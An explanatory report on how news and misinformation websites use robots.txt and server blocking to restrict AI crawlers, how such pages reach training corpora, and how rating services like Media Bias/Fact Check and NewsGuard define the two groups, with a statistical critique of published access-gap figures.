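# How news outlets and misinformation sites restrict AI crawlers, and what that means for training data

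## How AI crawlers, robots.txt and training corpora work

Web crawlers are programs that fetch pages automatically, following links from one page to the next. Search engines have run them since the 1990s. AI companies now run them too, either to gather the text from which language models learn or to look something up while a chatbot answers a question. A site owner who wants to keep some of these programs out can publish a plain-text file, robots.txt, with rules on which crawlers may fetch which pages. Many news publishers have done so, and most misinformation sites have not. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the two groups as of May 2025 and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. (Both figures leave out sites without a valid robots.txt file. The labels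 "reputable" and "misinformation" rest on the ratings of a service called Media Bias/Fact Check.)

The worry is that language models will learn from a worse mix of sources. The two percentages alone don't establish this, because a robots.txt rule only records what a site owner asks for. It doesn't show what crawlers then collect or what a model learns from that data.

### Reading a robots.txt file

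The Dutch engineer Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The file always has the same name and sits at the top level of a site, so a crawler knows where to look before it fetches anything else. Nearly every site has one: Calvano, in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted 12.2 million sites with a working file out of 12.9 million in July 2025. A short one for an imaginary newspaper could look like this:

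```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The blank lines separate three groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines, each giving the name by which a crawler identifies itself. The first group is for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives billions of web pages. `Disallow: /` covers every path, since all paths begin with a slash, so these two crawlers should fetch nothing. This is called a full disallow ("DisallowAll" in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' paper), and the 60.0% and 9.1% figures refer to rules of this kind.

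The second group is for ClaudeBot, the training crawler of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. ClaudeBot should stay out of the archive, except for the free part. A page inside `/archive/free/` matches both lines, so the longer match wins, whatever order the lines come in. If an allow line and a disallow line are equivalent, the allow line should win, and a path that matches neither is open. The video site Vimeo relies on the longer-match rule. Calvano shows that Vimeo's file closes everything to GPTBot and then reopens the blog and a handful of marketing sections, so GPTBot is only partly restricted there even though the file contains the line `Disallow: /`.

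The asterisk in the last group is a wildcard. It stands for any crawler that has no group of its own, and the second half of that definition is easy to overlook. A crawler that finds its own name in the file follows the rules under that name and ignores the wildcard group completely. The two sets of rules do not add up. In the example, then, ClaudeBot may fetch the drafts, which the newspaper presumably did not want; the owner would have to repeat the drafts line under ClaudeBot's name. (Two groups that both name ClaudeBot do add up. The standard requires crawlers to merge them.)

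Some site owners use the same precedence rule for the opposite purpose. They put `Disallow: /` under the wildcard, then add a group with `Allow: /` for each crawler they welcome, such as Google's search crawler. This default-deny file disallows GPTBot without naming it, so a researcher who only searches files for the names of AI crawlers will miss it. Sites that object to AI crawlers more commonly list them by name. Calvano's excerpt from the health site Healthline's file shows six names in a row, each with a full disallow. These lists become outdated because a crawler with a new name is covered only by the wildcard group, which on most such sites allows it to fetch the articles.

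A site with no robots.txt file is open to all crawlers. If the server answers a request for the file with an error code in the 400s, such as 404 ("not found"), the standard lets a crawler fetch anything on the site. If the server answers with a code in the 500s, which signals a problem with the server itself, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed. If the problem lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing.

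Code 403 ("forbidden") is also in the 400s, so if a firewall returns it when a crawler requests robots.txt, the standard allows the crawler to fetch everything on the site. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) requested robots.txt from 600 startup websites in October 2026, and seven answered with 401, 403 or 429. The researchers followed the standard and counted all seven as unrestricted, but warned that a firewall may have been blocking their program. The problem could be more common among news sites, which have more reason to run such firewalls.

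### What the different crawlers are for

Companies use AI crawlers for different purposes. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that index pages for AI-backed search, and crawlers that fetch a page on demand for a chatbot's answer. The last two are retrieval crawlers, which bring pages to a model that already exists. The larger companies use a separate crawler name for each purpose.

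| Operator | Collects training data | Indexes pages for search | Fetches a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | – | – |

Because AI crawlers have separate names, a newspaper can in principle keep its articles out of training and still appear in chatbot answers. OpenAI's documentation describes doing this by allowing OAI-SearchBot and disallowing GPTBot. The separation is less clean than it looks in the table. If a site allows both bots, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the pages for both purposes. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiates the visit. Anthropic lets site owners block its equivalent, Claude-User, through robots.txt. Liu and colleagues point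 out that a page fetched for an answer can still end up in training data if the company later trains on its conversation logs, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Site owners also can't check a company's assurance that it keeps pages collected by its search crawler out of training.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues based the 60.0% figure on a list of 63 AI user agents, which includes both training crawlers such as GPTBot and retrieval crawlers such as ChatGPT-User. A site that disallowed only a retrieval crawler would therefore count towards the 60.0%, even though it had not restricted training crawlers. The list also includes CCBot, which no AI company operates but which collects data that AI companies often use.

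Some of the names that site owners put on User-agent lines in robots.txt are control names, which look like the names of crawlers but only regulate how a company may use the text it fetches. The best known is Google-Extended. According to Google, it has no user-agent string of its own, so no program visits a site under that name. A rule for Google-Extended governs whether Google may use a page's text for certain purposes in its generative models, but Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page either way. Applebot-Extended works the same way, as does Webzio-Extended, from the data seller Webz.io.

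On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF that proposes `__usage_ai-training` as a shared robots.txt name for controlling AI training. A site owner would write a group under that name, with the usual allow and disallow lines, to state a preference about training to every participating company at once. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised support the same day, Microsoft from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027. Anthropic has already begun to recognise the signal, and gives priority to any rule that names ClaudeBot.

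Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a wildcard group never matches the new shared name, so a file that blocks every unlisted crawler sets no preference under that name. The site owner has to add a group for it. None of the files that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues read in 2025 could have contained such a group.

### Asking a crawler to stay away and refusing it

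Koster and colleagues state that the protocol's rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler whose operator ignores robots.txt gets the page like any other visitor. Liu and colleagues set up test sites and found that most of the large AI companies' crawlers followed the rules, but the crawler from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did not.

Site owners who don't want to rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt can use active blocking, in which the server refuses a crawler's requests. The server, or an intermediary service such as Cloudflare, first has to recognise the crawler. The simplest way is to check its declared user agent or network address; more elaborate systems examine small technical traits of the visiting software. The server or service then returns an error, a CAPTCHA or, in some cases, fake pages.

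Identifying crawlers by name is unreliable because any program can declare any name. Common Crawl warns that other crawlers falsely present themselves as its crawler, CCBot, so it runs the real one from dedicated IP addresses that site owners can look up. A crawler can also pass itself off as an ordinary browser, which defeats any block that relies on the declared name.

Active blocking is stronger than a request, but less selective. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues describe it as all-or-nothing, because a publisher that blocks a company's crawler may also lose the search traffic that company sends. It also doesn't work on control names such as Google-Extended, because no crawler identifies itself by that name. A publisher can block Google's actual crawler only by also withholding its pages from Google Search. Liu and colleagues therefore list Google among the companies that active blocking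 cannot stop from using pages for AI training.

Blocking a crawler's network addresses can interfere with a robots.txt opt-out. Anthropic advises site owners not to opt out this way, because a blocked crawler can't read the robots.txt file in which the owner has asked it to stay away.

A site may use one method, both or neither, and its robots.txt file doesn't show whether its server blocks crawlers. Some sites block AI crawlers at the server even though their robots.txt files allow all crawlers. The 60.0% and 9.1% figures cover only robots.txt requests.

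### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a report on the council's budget. A crawler finds the address through a link on another page or through the sitemap, a list of pages that many owners announce in robots.txt. It checks the robots.txt rules that apply to its name and requests the page. If the crawler is GPTBot or ClaudeBot, the report goes into a company's private store, where outsiders can't look it up.

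If CCBot made the request, the report goes into Common Crawl's archive, which anyone can download. Common Crawl releases the archive in snapshots, each from one round of crawling. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the collection as a sample of the web that usually includes only a randomly selected part of a site. So the budget report may be absent from a given snapshot even if the newspaper never restricted CCBot. The archive also contains some articles from publishers that have restricted CCBot, and publishers have quarrelled with Common Crawl over articles they wanted removed.

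At this stage the budget report is still a web page, with menus, scripts and a cookie notice around it. People building a training corpus (the text a language model learns from before its developers tune it for use) first extract the article, then filter it. Typical filters identify the language and discard pages that are very short, repetitive or full of obscenities. These filters mostly check form, so a fabricated story in clean, complete sentences will pass as easily as the budget report, and perhaps more easily than a genuine local news page cluttered with advertising.

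The next step is deduplication. The same agency story can appear on hundreds of newspaper sites, and a model gains little from training on it hundreds of times. Corpus builders therefore search for identical or nearly identical passages and keep one copy. Which copy they keep is largely accidental, so text that one newspaper paid an agency for may remain in the corpus under another newspaper's address.

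Finally, the developer combines the web text with data from other sources. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists openly available datasets, datasets the company buys or obtains by agreement with other organisations, and some data from users. A publisher can therefore close its site to every AI crawler and still have its articles in a corpus under a licence. Developers also decide how heavily to draw on each source during training, so a site's share of the stored text can differ from its share of the text used in training.

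AI companies rarely publish the final mix of data they use, so researchers who want to know which sites are in training data mostly study open corpora such as C4, FineWeb and CulturaX. All three derive from Common Crawl.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is the oldest of these corpora. Researchers at Google built it from a single April 2019 snapshot. They kept pages in English, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, threw out any page with a word from a list of obscenities, and removed repeated three-sentence passages. Google and Meta have both trained models on it.

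FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, is far larger. Its first version drew on 96 snapshots, from 2013 to April 2024, and came to about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its builders extracted the text from the raw pages themselves. They removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so an article that CCBot fetched in different years can appear more than once.

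In 2023, researchers at the University of Oregon and Adobe released CulturaX, a dataset covering 167 languages. They merged mC4 (the multilingual version of C4) and OSCAR, two collections that other teams had already extracted from Common Crawl snapshots, then cleaned and deduplicated the result again.

For all three corpora, the relevant robots.txt rule is the one for CCBot. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but not CCBot does nothing to keep its articles out of these corpora. For C4, even a rule against CCBot has no effect if the site added it after April 2019.

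## Deciding which sites count as news and which as misinformation

The 60.0% and 9.1% figures depend on two lists of sites, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues drew from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Dave Van Zandt founded that website in 2015 to rate the politics and accuracy of news outlets. In an earlier comparison, *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) used scores from NewsGuard, the rating company where they worked. They checked the 500 news sites that drew the most reader engagement over a recent 90-day period. MBFC and NewsGuard measure different things, and the researchers also drew the line between news and misinformation differently.

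### The Media Bias/Fact Check lists

MBFC gives each outlet a category, which usually reflects its politics, and separate grades for factual reporting and overall credibility. To get onto a list, a site had to meet every condition in its row:

| List | MBFC category | Factual reporting | Credibility | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable | Pro-Science, Least Biased, Left-Center or Right-Center | High or Very High | High | 3,369 |
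| Misinformation | Questionable Source or Conspiracy-Pseudoscience | Low or Very Low | Low | 710 |

The factual reporting grade comes from a score between 0 (best) and 10. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, failed fact checks and other documented misinformation make up 40% of the score, poor sourcing 25%, lack of transparency about owners and authors 25%, and one-sidedness 10%. The Low grade starts at 6.5. A site with no documented misinformation can score at most 6.0, so under the formula alone it can't get a Low grade, however secretive or slanted it is. However, MBFC sometimes lowers a grade by a level or two for poor transparency. It has also used this formula only since January 2025, so some of the grades in the study probably date from an older method.

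The credibility grade depends partly on a site's traffic and age. MBFC awards up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for political moderation, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for being at least ten years old, and a site needs 6 points for a High grade. A Left-Center site with High factual reporting gets 3 points for its reporting and 2 for moderation, so it gets onto the reputable list only if it also has some traffic or is at least ten years old. Traffic and age don't affect which sites count as misinformation, because a Questionable or Conspiracy-Pseudoscience label automatically gives a site Low credibility. The reputable list therefore leans somewhat towards older and busier sites, which may also be the ones with staff to maintain a robots.txt file.

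Many sites are on neither list. According to the July 2026 totals in Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, 3,910 of about 10,600 graded sources (37%) are graded Mostly Factual or Mixed for factual reporting, which rules them out of both lists. The reputable list also excludes every outlet in the Left and Right categories, however accurate. Of the 3,160 sources with Low credibility, at most 1,365 have the Low or Very Low factual grade that the misinformation list requires. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues therefore compare two extremes, and the gap in crawler access between a good newspaper and a mediocre one is presumably smaller.

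MBFC mostly covers English-language outlets and rates them on a scale designed around US politics, so the lists are of little use for studying news in languages such as Hindi or Portuguese.

### NewsGuard's Trust Scores

NewsGuard gives each site a Trust Score from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site receives all the points for each criterion it passes and none for those it fails.

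| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
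| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

Brewster and colleagues divided the scale at 60 and 80, which put 23 of the 500 sites in the low-quality group, 63 in the medium and 414 in the high. They kept the sites in the middle of the scale, and the medium group fell between the other two in how often its sites restricted AI crawlers.

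A site can rate as low quality on this scale without publishing misinformation. One that fails all four transparency criteria (the last four in the table), never publishes corrections and mixes news with opinion loses 50 points and falls in the low group, even if everything it prints is true. A site that fails the two most heavily weighted criteria but passes the other seven scores 60, just above the range that NewsGuard calls unreliable. The low-quality examples that Brewster and colleagues name include ZeroHedge, which scores 15 and spreads debunked conspiracy theories, and Bipartisan Report, which scores 57.5 and is criticized for mixing news and opinion without disclosing its liberal agenda.

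The cut-off scores are also a choice, and researchers set them differently. NewsGuard itself treats 60 as the line between reliable and unreliable, but its current bands have no boundary at 80, and it describes any site with 75 to 99 points as "Generally Credible". *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts sites as low-credibility at 30 or below and as mainstream above 60, and puts those in between in neither class.

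### MSNBC and the problem of 23 sites

MSNBC, the American cable news channel now called MS NOW, had a Trust Score of 49.5 in the 2024 analysis, so Brewster and colleagues counted its website as low-quality. It was the only site in that group that disallowed all seven crawlers they checked. With MSNBC included, low-quality sites disallowed an average of about 0.35 crawlers each. The researchers report that the average would drop to 0.04 without it, which works out to a single disallowed crawler across the other 22 sites. MSNBC therefore accounts for nearly all of the restriction in the low-quality group.

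NewsGuard (2022) explained that MSNBC's score had fallen to 52, below 60 for the first time, mainly because its website now heavily promoted material from the channel's opinion shows, including false claims that it left uncorrected. Fox News fell to 57 in the same week for similar reasons. On its *MSNBC* page, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) also blames the hosts and guests, and describes the straight news reporting as highly factual. MBFC rates the outlet Left, with Mixed factual reporting and Medium credibility, so MSNBC belongs on neither list under Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' rules. The cut-offs in the Bluesky study would also exclude it. The doubtful label weakens the evidence for NewsGuard's conclusion, because removing MSNBC widens the access gap.

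A group of 23 is too small for a precise percentage, whichever sites are in it. Brewster and colleagues found that 91% of the low-quality sites allowed all seven crawlers, which means that 2 of the 23 restricted at least one. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. The simplest textbook formula gives a lower limit below zero here, which is impossible, so the Wilson interval is a better choice. For a share *p* among *n* sites, with *z* = 1.96, its two limits are:

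$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p* = 2/23 = 0.087 and *n* = 23, this comes to (0.170 ± 0.142) / 1.167, or about 2% to 27%. The 9.1% figure for the MBFC misinformation list comes from 45 of the 493 sites with a valid robots.txt file, and the same formula gives about 7% to 12%. The two point estimates (8.7% and 9.1%) are close, but NewsGuard's data would also fit a true rate three times as high. Even 27% is far below the interval for NewsGuard's high-quality sites, about 62% to 71%, so there is a gap, but its size is uncertain because the group of 23 sites is small.

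These intervals are too narrow because they treat each site as an independent case. MBFC has documented more than 1,000 websites from politically connected networks, many of which imitate local newspapers. Sites in the same network may well share a robots.txt template. If the list includes such networks, the 493 sites reflect fewer than 493 separate decisions.

### How well the raters agree

The access gap could reflect one editor's taste if each service's ratings were mostly particular to that service. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, which had 1,691 sites in common. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two sets' ratings rise exactly in step. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts broadly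 agree on the relative quality of sites. However, the sets aren't fully independent. One of them, the Iffy index, consists of sites that MBFC rated low in credibility, so part of the agreement comes from counting MBFC's judgements twice. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that combining the ratings would not remove a bias common to all the raters.

Raters agree about the order of sites but not about where to draw the line between news and misinformation. When Lin and colleagues put every set of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the sites rated by one panel of fact-checkers fell below 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by another service, Ad Fontes Media. Part of the difference comes from which sites each chose to rate, but it still means that a cut-off for one service's ratings can't be applied to another's.

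A small Italian comparison shows how this affects labels with only two values. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared NewsGuard's and the Global Disinformation Index's assessments of 31 news sites. The two organisations agreed on 24 of them, or 77.4%. NewsGuard passed 27 sites and the Index passed 20, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. All seven disputed sites passed with NewsGuard and failed with the Index, and the disagreements mostly concerned transparency, such as whether a site declared its funding and ownership. Of the 11 sites that at least one organisation failed, both failed only four. The sample consisted of established Italian outlets, and agreement would probably be higher on outright hoax sites, but the low end of the scale matters most for the access gap.

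Running the analysis twice, with a different service each time, reduces the dependence on a single one. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* did this with NewsGuard and MBFC.

All of these ratings describe whole sites. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, notes that a NewsGuard score doesn't measure the accuracy of individual articles. Lin and colleagues add that low-quality sites often reprint stories from better sources such as the Associated Press. A crawler collects pages, so some of what it takes from a misinformation site will be accurate news agency stories.

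### Ratings that change

Brewster and colleagues' article originally mentioned the Epoch Times. An editor's note says that NewsGuard later removed the reference because the site's score had "improved markedly". NewsGuard invites publishers to fix the failings it lists, and nearly a quarter of the sites it rates have changed something to get a higher score, according to its *Updates to Ratings* page. A site with 45 points could reach 62.5 by disclosing its owner, naming its editor and identifying its writers, without changing anything else in its articles.

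A change in a site's NewsGuard score affects a two-way label only if the score crosses the cutoff. The New York Times lost its perfect score in April 2024 (Maher, 2024, *Newsguard downgrades credibility scores for New York Times*), but its new score of 87.5 kept it in the high-quality group. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, but still warns against splitting sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy. According to the team's conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), results based on the full score stay consistent across versions of the database, while two-way labels can distort trends. The slides also report that about 76% of sources are US-based, so NewsGuard's coverage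 is skewed towards the US.

### Charges of bias, and NewsGuard's commercial interest

Critics of MBFC mostly attack its method. Wikipedia's *Media Bias/Fact Check* article cites the Columbia Journalism Review, which called the site an amateur attempt at categorising media bias, and the Poynter Institute, which called its method "in no way scientific". MBFC has no paid employees and relies on three volunteers for support, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. MBFC replies that no accepted scientific standard for measuring media bias exists, and that it offers structured human judgements with published reasons. The criticism applies most directly to the political categories, but these also affect which outlets count as reputable. MBFC calls an outlet Left-Center at −4.9 on its scale and Left at −5.0, and a Left rating keeps an outlet off the list.

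MBFC gives Low credibility to 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones. It attributes the difference to the number of right-leaning sites that users submit, networks of imitation local papers, and false claims about topics such as vaccines and elections. Critics also accuse NewsGuard of bias against the right. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, an article for the conservative site NewsBusters, Vazquez (2023) calculated that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average. NewsGuard (2024) replied to similar accusations by pointing out that Fox News outscored MSNBC and the Washington Examiner outscored the New York Times.

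A difference in averages can't settle this, since it would also appear if right-leaning sites followed the criteria less often. Lühring and colleagues think that is the likelier explanation. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), a press release on their study, Lühring says small hyperpartisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard scores. The team also checked by hand for sites missing from the database in the US, UK and Germany and found no political pattern among them. This check is decent evidence that NewsGuard doesn't select sites by their politics, but it doesn't show that the nine criteria are the right ones. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual scores.

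According to Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission moved against NewsGuard after complaints from the broadcaster Newsmax, and NewsGuard sued.

Because of the political skew, neither service's ratings alone can show whether the gap in AI crawler access is associated with accuracy or with political moderation. The MBFC lists compare accurate, politically moderate outlets with inaccurate outlets of any politics. Separating the two factors would take a third list, of accurate but strongly partisan outlets.

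NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the subject. Sibarium (2026) reports in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that it began offering its ratings to AI companies in February 2023, and a disclosure at the end of Brewster and colleagues' article says that NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies. The article's warning that chatbots may have to rely on poor sources is also an argument for buying source ratings. Anyone can check the robots.txt part of the analysis because the files are public, but the scores are harder to check because only paying customers can see the full database. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five scores as examples.

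## Comparing the robots.txt files of the two groups

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues fetched the robots.txt file of every site on their two lists and searched it for the names of 63 AI user agents. They took the names from Dark Visitors (an online catalogue of crawlers), Cloudflare's list of known bots, a public list called ai.robots.txt, and Liu and colleagues' study, then checked them by hand.

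Some websites respond differently depending on the visitor's country, so the researchers ran their program from seven locations: Germany, Sweden, the United States, Brazil, and one each in Africa, Asia and Australia. They fetched each site's robots.txt file three times and kept the most permissive valid result, so a site that returned both a strict file and an open one counts as open. This can only lower the share of restrictive sites, and it probably changed little, since the researchers saw a similar pattern from every location. They also requested each homepage to tell sites without a robots.txt file from sites that had gone offline.

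A file counted as valid if the server returned it with a success code and it contained readable plain text.

| | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the list | 3,369 | 710 |
| Working sites | 3,299 | 672 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 (96.4%) | 493 (73.4%) |
| Of those, naming at least one AI agent | 61.3% | 12.3% |
| Of those, with a full disallow for at least one AI agent | 1,908 (60.0%) | 45 (9.1%) |
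| Of those, partly restricting at least one AI agent | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(The paper prints 73.8% for the misinformation sites with a valid file, but 493 of 672 is 73.4%.)

Reputable news sites fully disallowed 98.4% of the AI agents they named in robots.txt, while misinformation sites fully disallowed 72.7%, so a mention on a misinformation site is somewhat more likely to partially restrict the agent or allow it. In other industries, a mention can be weak evidence of blocking. Mehri and colleagues found that 98 startups named GPTBot in their files, but only 11 of them blocked it. The comparison should therefore use full disallows instead of mentions.

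### Rates for individual crawlers

The 60.0% includes every site that disallows at least one of 63 crawler names, so the rate for any single crawler is lower. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues give exact rates for the names disallowed most often, using copies of the robots.txt files that the Internet Archive had saved by 1 May 2025.

| User agent | Reputable | Misinformation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
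| GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.7% | 11 |
| CCBot | 48.2% | 3.1% | 16 |
| Google-Extended | 43.5% | 3.1% | 14 |
| ClaudeBot | 42.0% | 2.9% | 14 |

The CCBot row is the relevant one for open corpora such as FineWeb, which are built from Common Crawl. Slightly more than half of the reputable sites did not fully disallow CCBot, so the 60.0% figure overstates how much reputable news had opted out of Common Crawl.

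The ratios in the table are all larger than the ratio of 60.0% to 9.1%, which is 6.6, because the misinformation sites with a full disallow often did not apply it to the best-known training crawlers. Only about half of them disallowed GPTBot, compared with nearly nine in ten of the reputable sites with a full disallow. The second and third most frequently disallowed names on misinformation sites were Amazonbot and PetalBot, the crawler for Huawei's search engine. Some of those site owners may only have wanted to stop a bot from using up their bandwidth. Counting every site that disallows any of the 63 names therefore makes the two groups' treatment of training crawlers look more alike than it was.

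### Sites without a valid file

The 60.0% and 9.1% figures exclude 120 working reputable sites (4%) and 179 working misinformation sites (27%) because they returned no valid robots.txt file. A site with no file is open to every crawler, so the comparison leaves out open sites, including a much larger share of the misinformation group than of the reputable group.

Across all working sites, including those without a robots.txt file, 1,908 of 3,299 news outlets (57.8%) and 45 of 672 misinformation sites (6.7%) fully disallow at least one AI crawler. The difference between the groups stays at about 51 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 6.6 to 8.6. The original shares cover only sites that publish a robots.txt file. The recomputed shares are better for estimating how many sites a crawler that obeys robots.txt may visit.

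The 6.7% could still be too low. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues put every failed request in one category, so the 179 sites may include some with server errors, which close a site to crawlers, and some whose firewalls blocked the researchers' program. In the extreme case, if all 179 misinformation sites without a valid file were closed and all 120 reputable ones were open, the misinformation share would be 33.3%, against 57.8% for reputable sites, and the access gap would shrink to about 24 points. The true share is probably much closer to 6.7%. Among the 600 startups in Mehri and colleagues' sample, 73 returned a code in the 400s, and only 11 returned a server error or failed to respond. Misinformation sites may be less well maintained than startups' websites, but it would be surprising if server errors explained most of their missing files.

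### NewsGuard's smaller check, and a later one

In their September 2024 comparison, Brewster and colleagues looked for seven user agents: CCBot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Anthropic-ai, Google-Extended, PerplexityBot and ByteDance's ByteSpider. They found that 67% of high-quality sites disallowed at least one of them, compared with 37% of medium-quality sites and 9% of low-quality sites. High-quality sites disallowed an average of three, and medium-quality sites between one and two.

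The 67% is higher than the 60.0% in the later study, even though Brewster and colleagues looked for far fewer crawler names. Much of the difference is probably because they studied only the most popular sites. They also don't explain whether they counted a partial restriction as a request to stay away, or how they handled sites with no robots.txt file. Because the analysis included so few low-quality sites, it is best read as an earlier sign that the gap exists under a different set of ratings.

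Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) made a third comparison in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, using robots.txt files fetched in September 2025 from 3,668 outlets that MBFC had rated. They sorted the outlets by factual reporting grade alone, without the conditions on credibility and political category used for the earlier lists. GPTBot was disallowed by 55.4% of outlets with high factual reporting, 8.4% of those with mixed reporting and 3.7% of those with low reporting. The figures for high and low reporting are close to the 52.5% and 4.7% that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found for GPTBot four months earlier, which suggests that the gap doesn't depend on the extra conditions. Because both teams relied on MBFC, the agreement supports their reading of the files but isn't evidence that the ratings are accurate.

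Surprisingly, mixed outlets were nearly as open to GPTBot as the least accurate outlets, rather than about halfway between the extremes. This suggests that the main difference is between highly rated outlets and everyone else. If a crawler obeys robots.txt, the ratio of accurate to mediocre reporting in its data would fall almost as much as the ratio of accurate reporting to misinformation. NewsGuard's medium-quality sites look different, with 37% restricting at least one crawler. They are popular sites, and many of them may be better outlets than those MBFC grades as Mixed. The 37% figure is also imprecise because the group has only 63 sites, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 49%.

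Counting only GPTBot blocks also misses sites that restrict other AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Such a newspaper is classed as open if only GPTBot is considered, but as restrictive if blocking any of 63 crawler names is enough. Separate rates for several crawlers describe these policies better than either measure.

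### Averages that don't fit together

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also report how many AI agents the sites shut out, and here their numbers conflict:

- Reputable sites named 15.5 AI agents on average, with a standard deviation of 12.6. Misinformation sites named 0.77, with a standard deviation of 3.2.
- About 40% of reputable sites disallowed no AI agents, around 25% disallowed more than 10, and the maximum was 54.
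- By early 2025, the median reputable site disallowed more than 25 agents, and the upper quartile was close to 50.

(The difference between naming and disallowing doesn't explain the conflict, because reputable sites disallowed 98.4% of the agents they named.)

The median and the second statement can't both be right. If a quarter of the sites disallowed more than 10 agents, then three quarters disallowed 10 or fewer, so the median is at most 10. Leaving out the sites that disallowed none doesn't resolve the conflict, because the sites that disallowed more than 10 would still make up only 42% of the rest (25 of the remaining 60 percentage points), which is less than half.

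The mean of 15.5 is easier to rescue. Suppose first that it covers all 3,179 reputable files. With 40% of the sites at zero and another 35% at 10 or fewer, the top quarter would have to average at least

$$\frac{15.5 - 0.35 \times 10}{0.25} = 48$$

agents each. That is just about possible with a maximum of 54. However, a distribution with so many zeros and so many sites near 48 has a standard deviation of at least 19, and the reported one is 12.6. So the mean almost certainly covers only the 61.3% of files that name at least one AI agent. On that reading, about 41% of the sites in the average disallow more than 10 agents, and a mean of 15.5 with a standard deviation of 12.6 is unremarkable.

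The misinformation average must use a different denominator. Every file that names an AI agent names at least one, so an average over such files can't be lower than 1. The 0.77 therefore covers all 493 files, including those that name none. If this is what happened, the two averages in the paper aren't comparable, and they need converting with the shares of files that name an AI agent (61.3% and 12.3%):

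| Average number of AI agents named | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Over all valid files | about 9.5 | 0.77 |
| Over files that name at least one | 15.5 | about 6.3 |

When the same denominator is used for both groups, the difference between them is about twelvefold across all robots.txt files, and two and a half times among the files that name any AI agent. Most of the difference is therefore in whether a site restricts AI crawlers at all. The paper's figures suggest a twentyfold difference because their denominators don't match.

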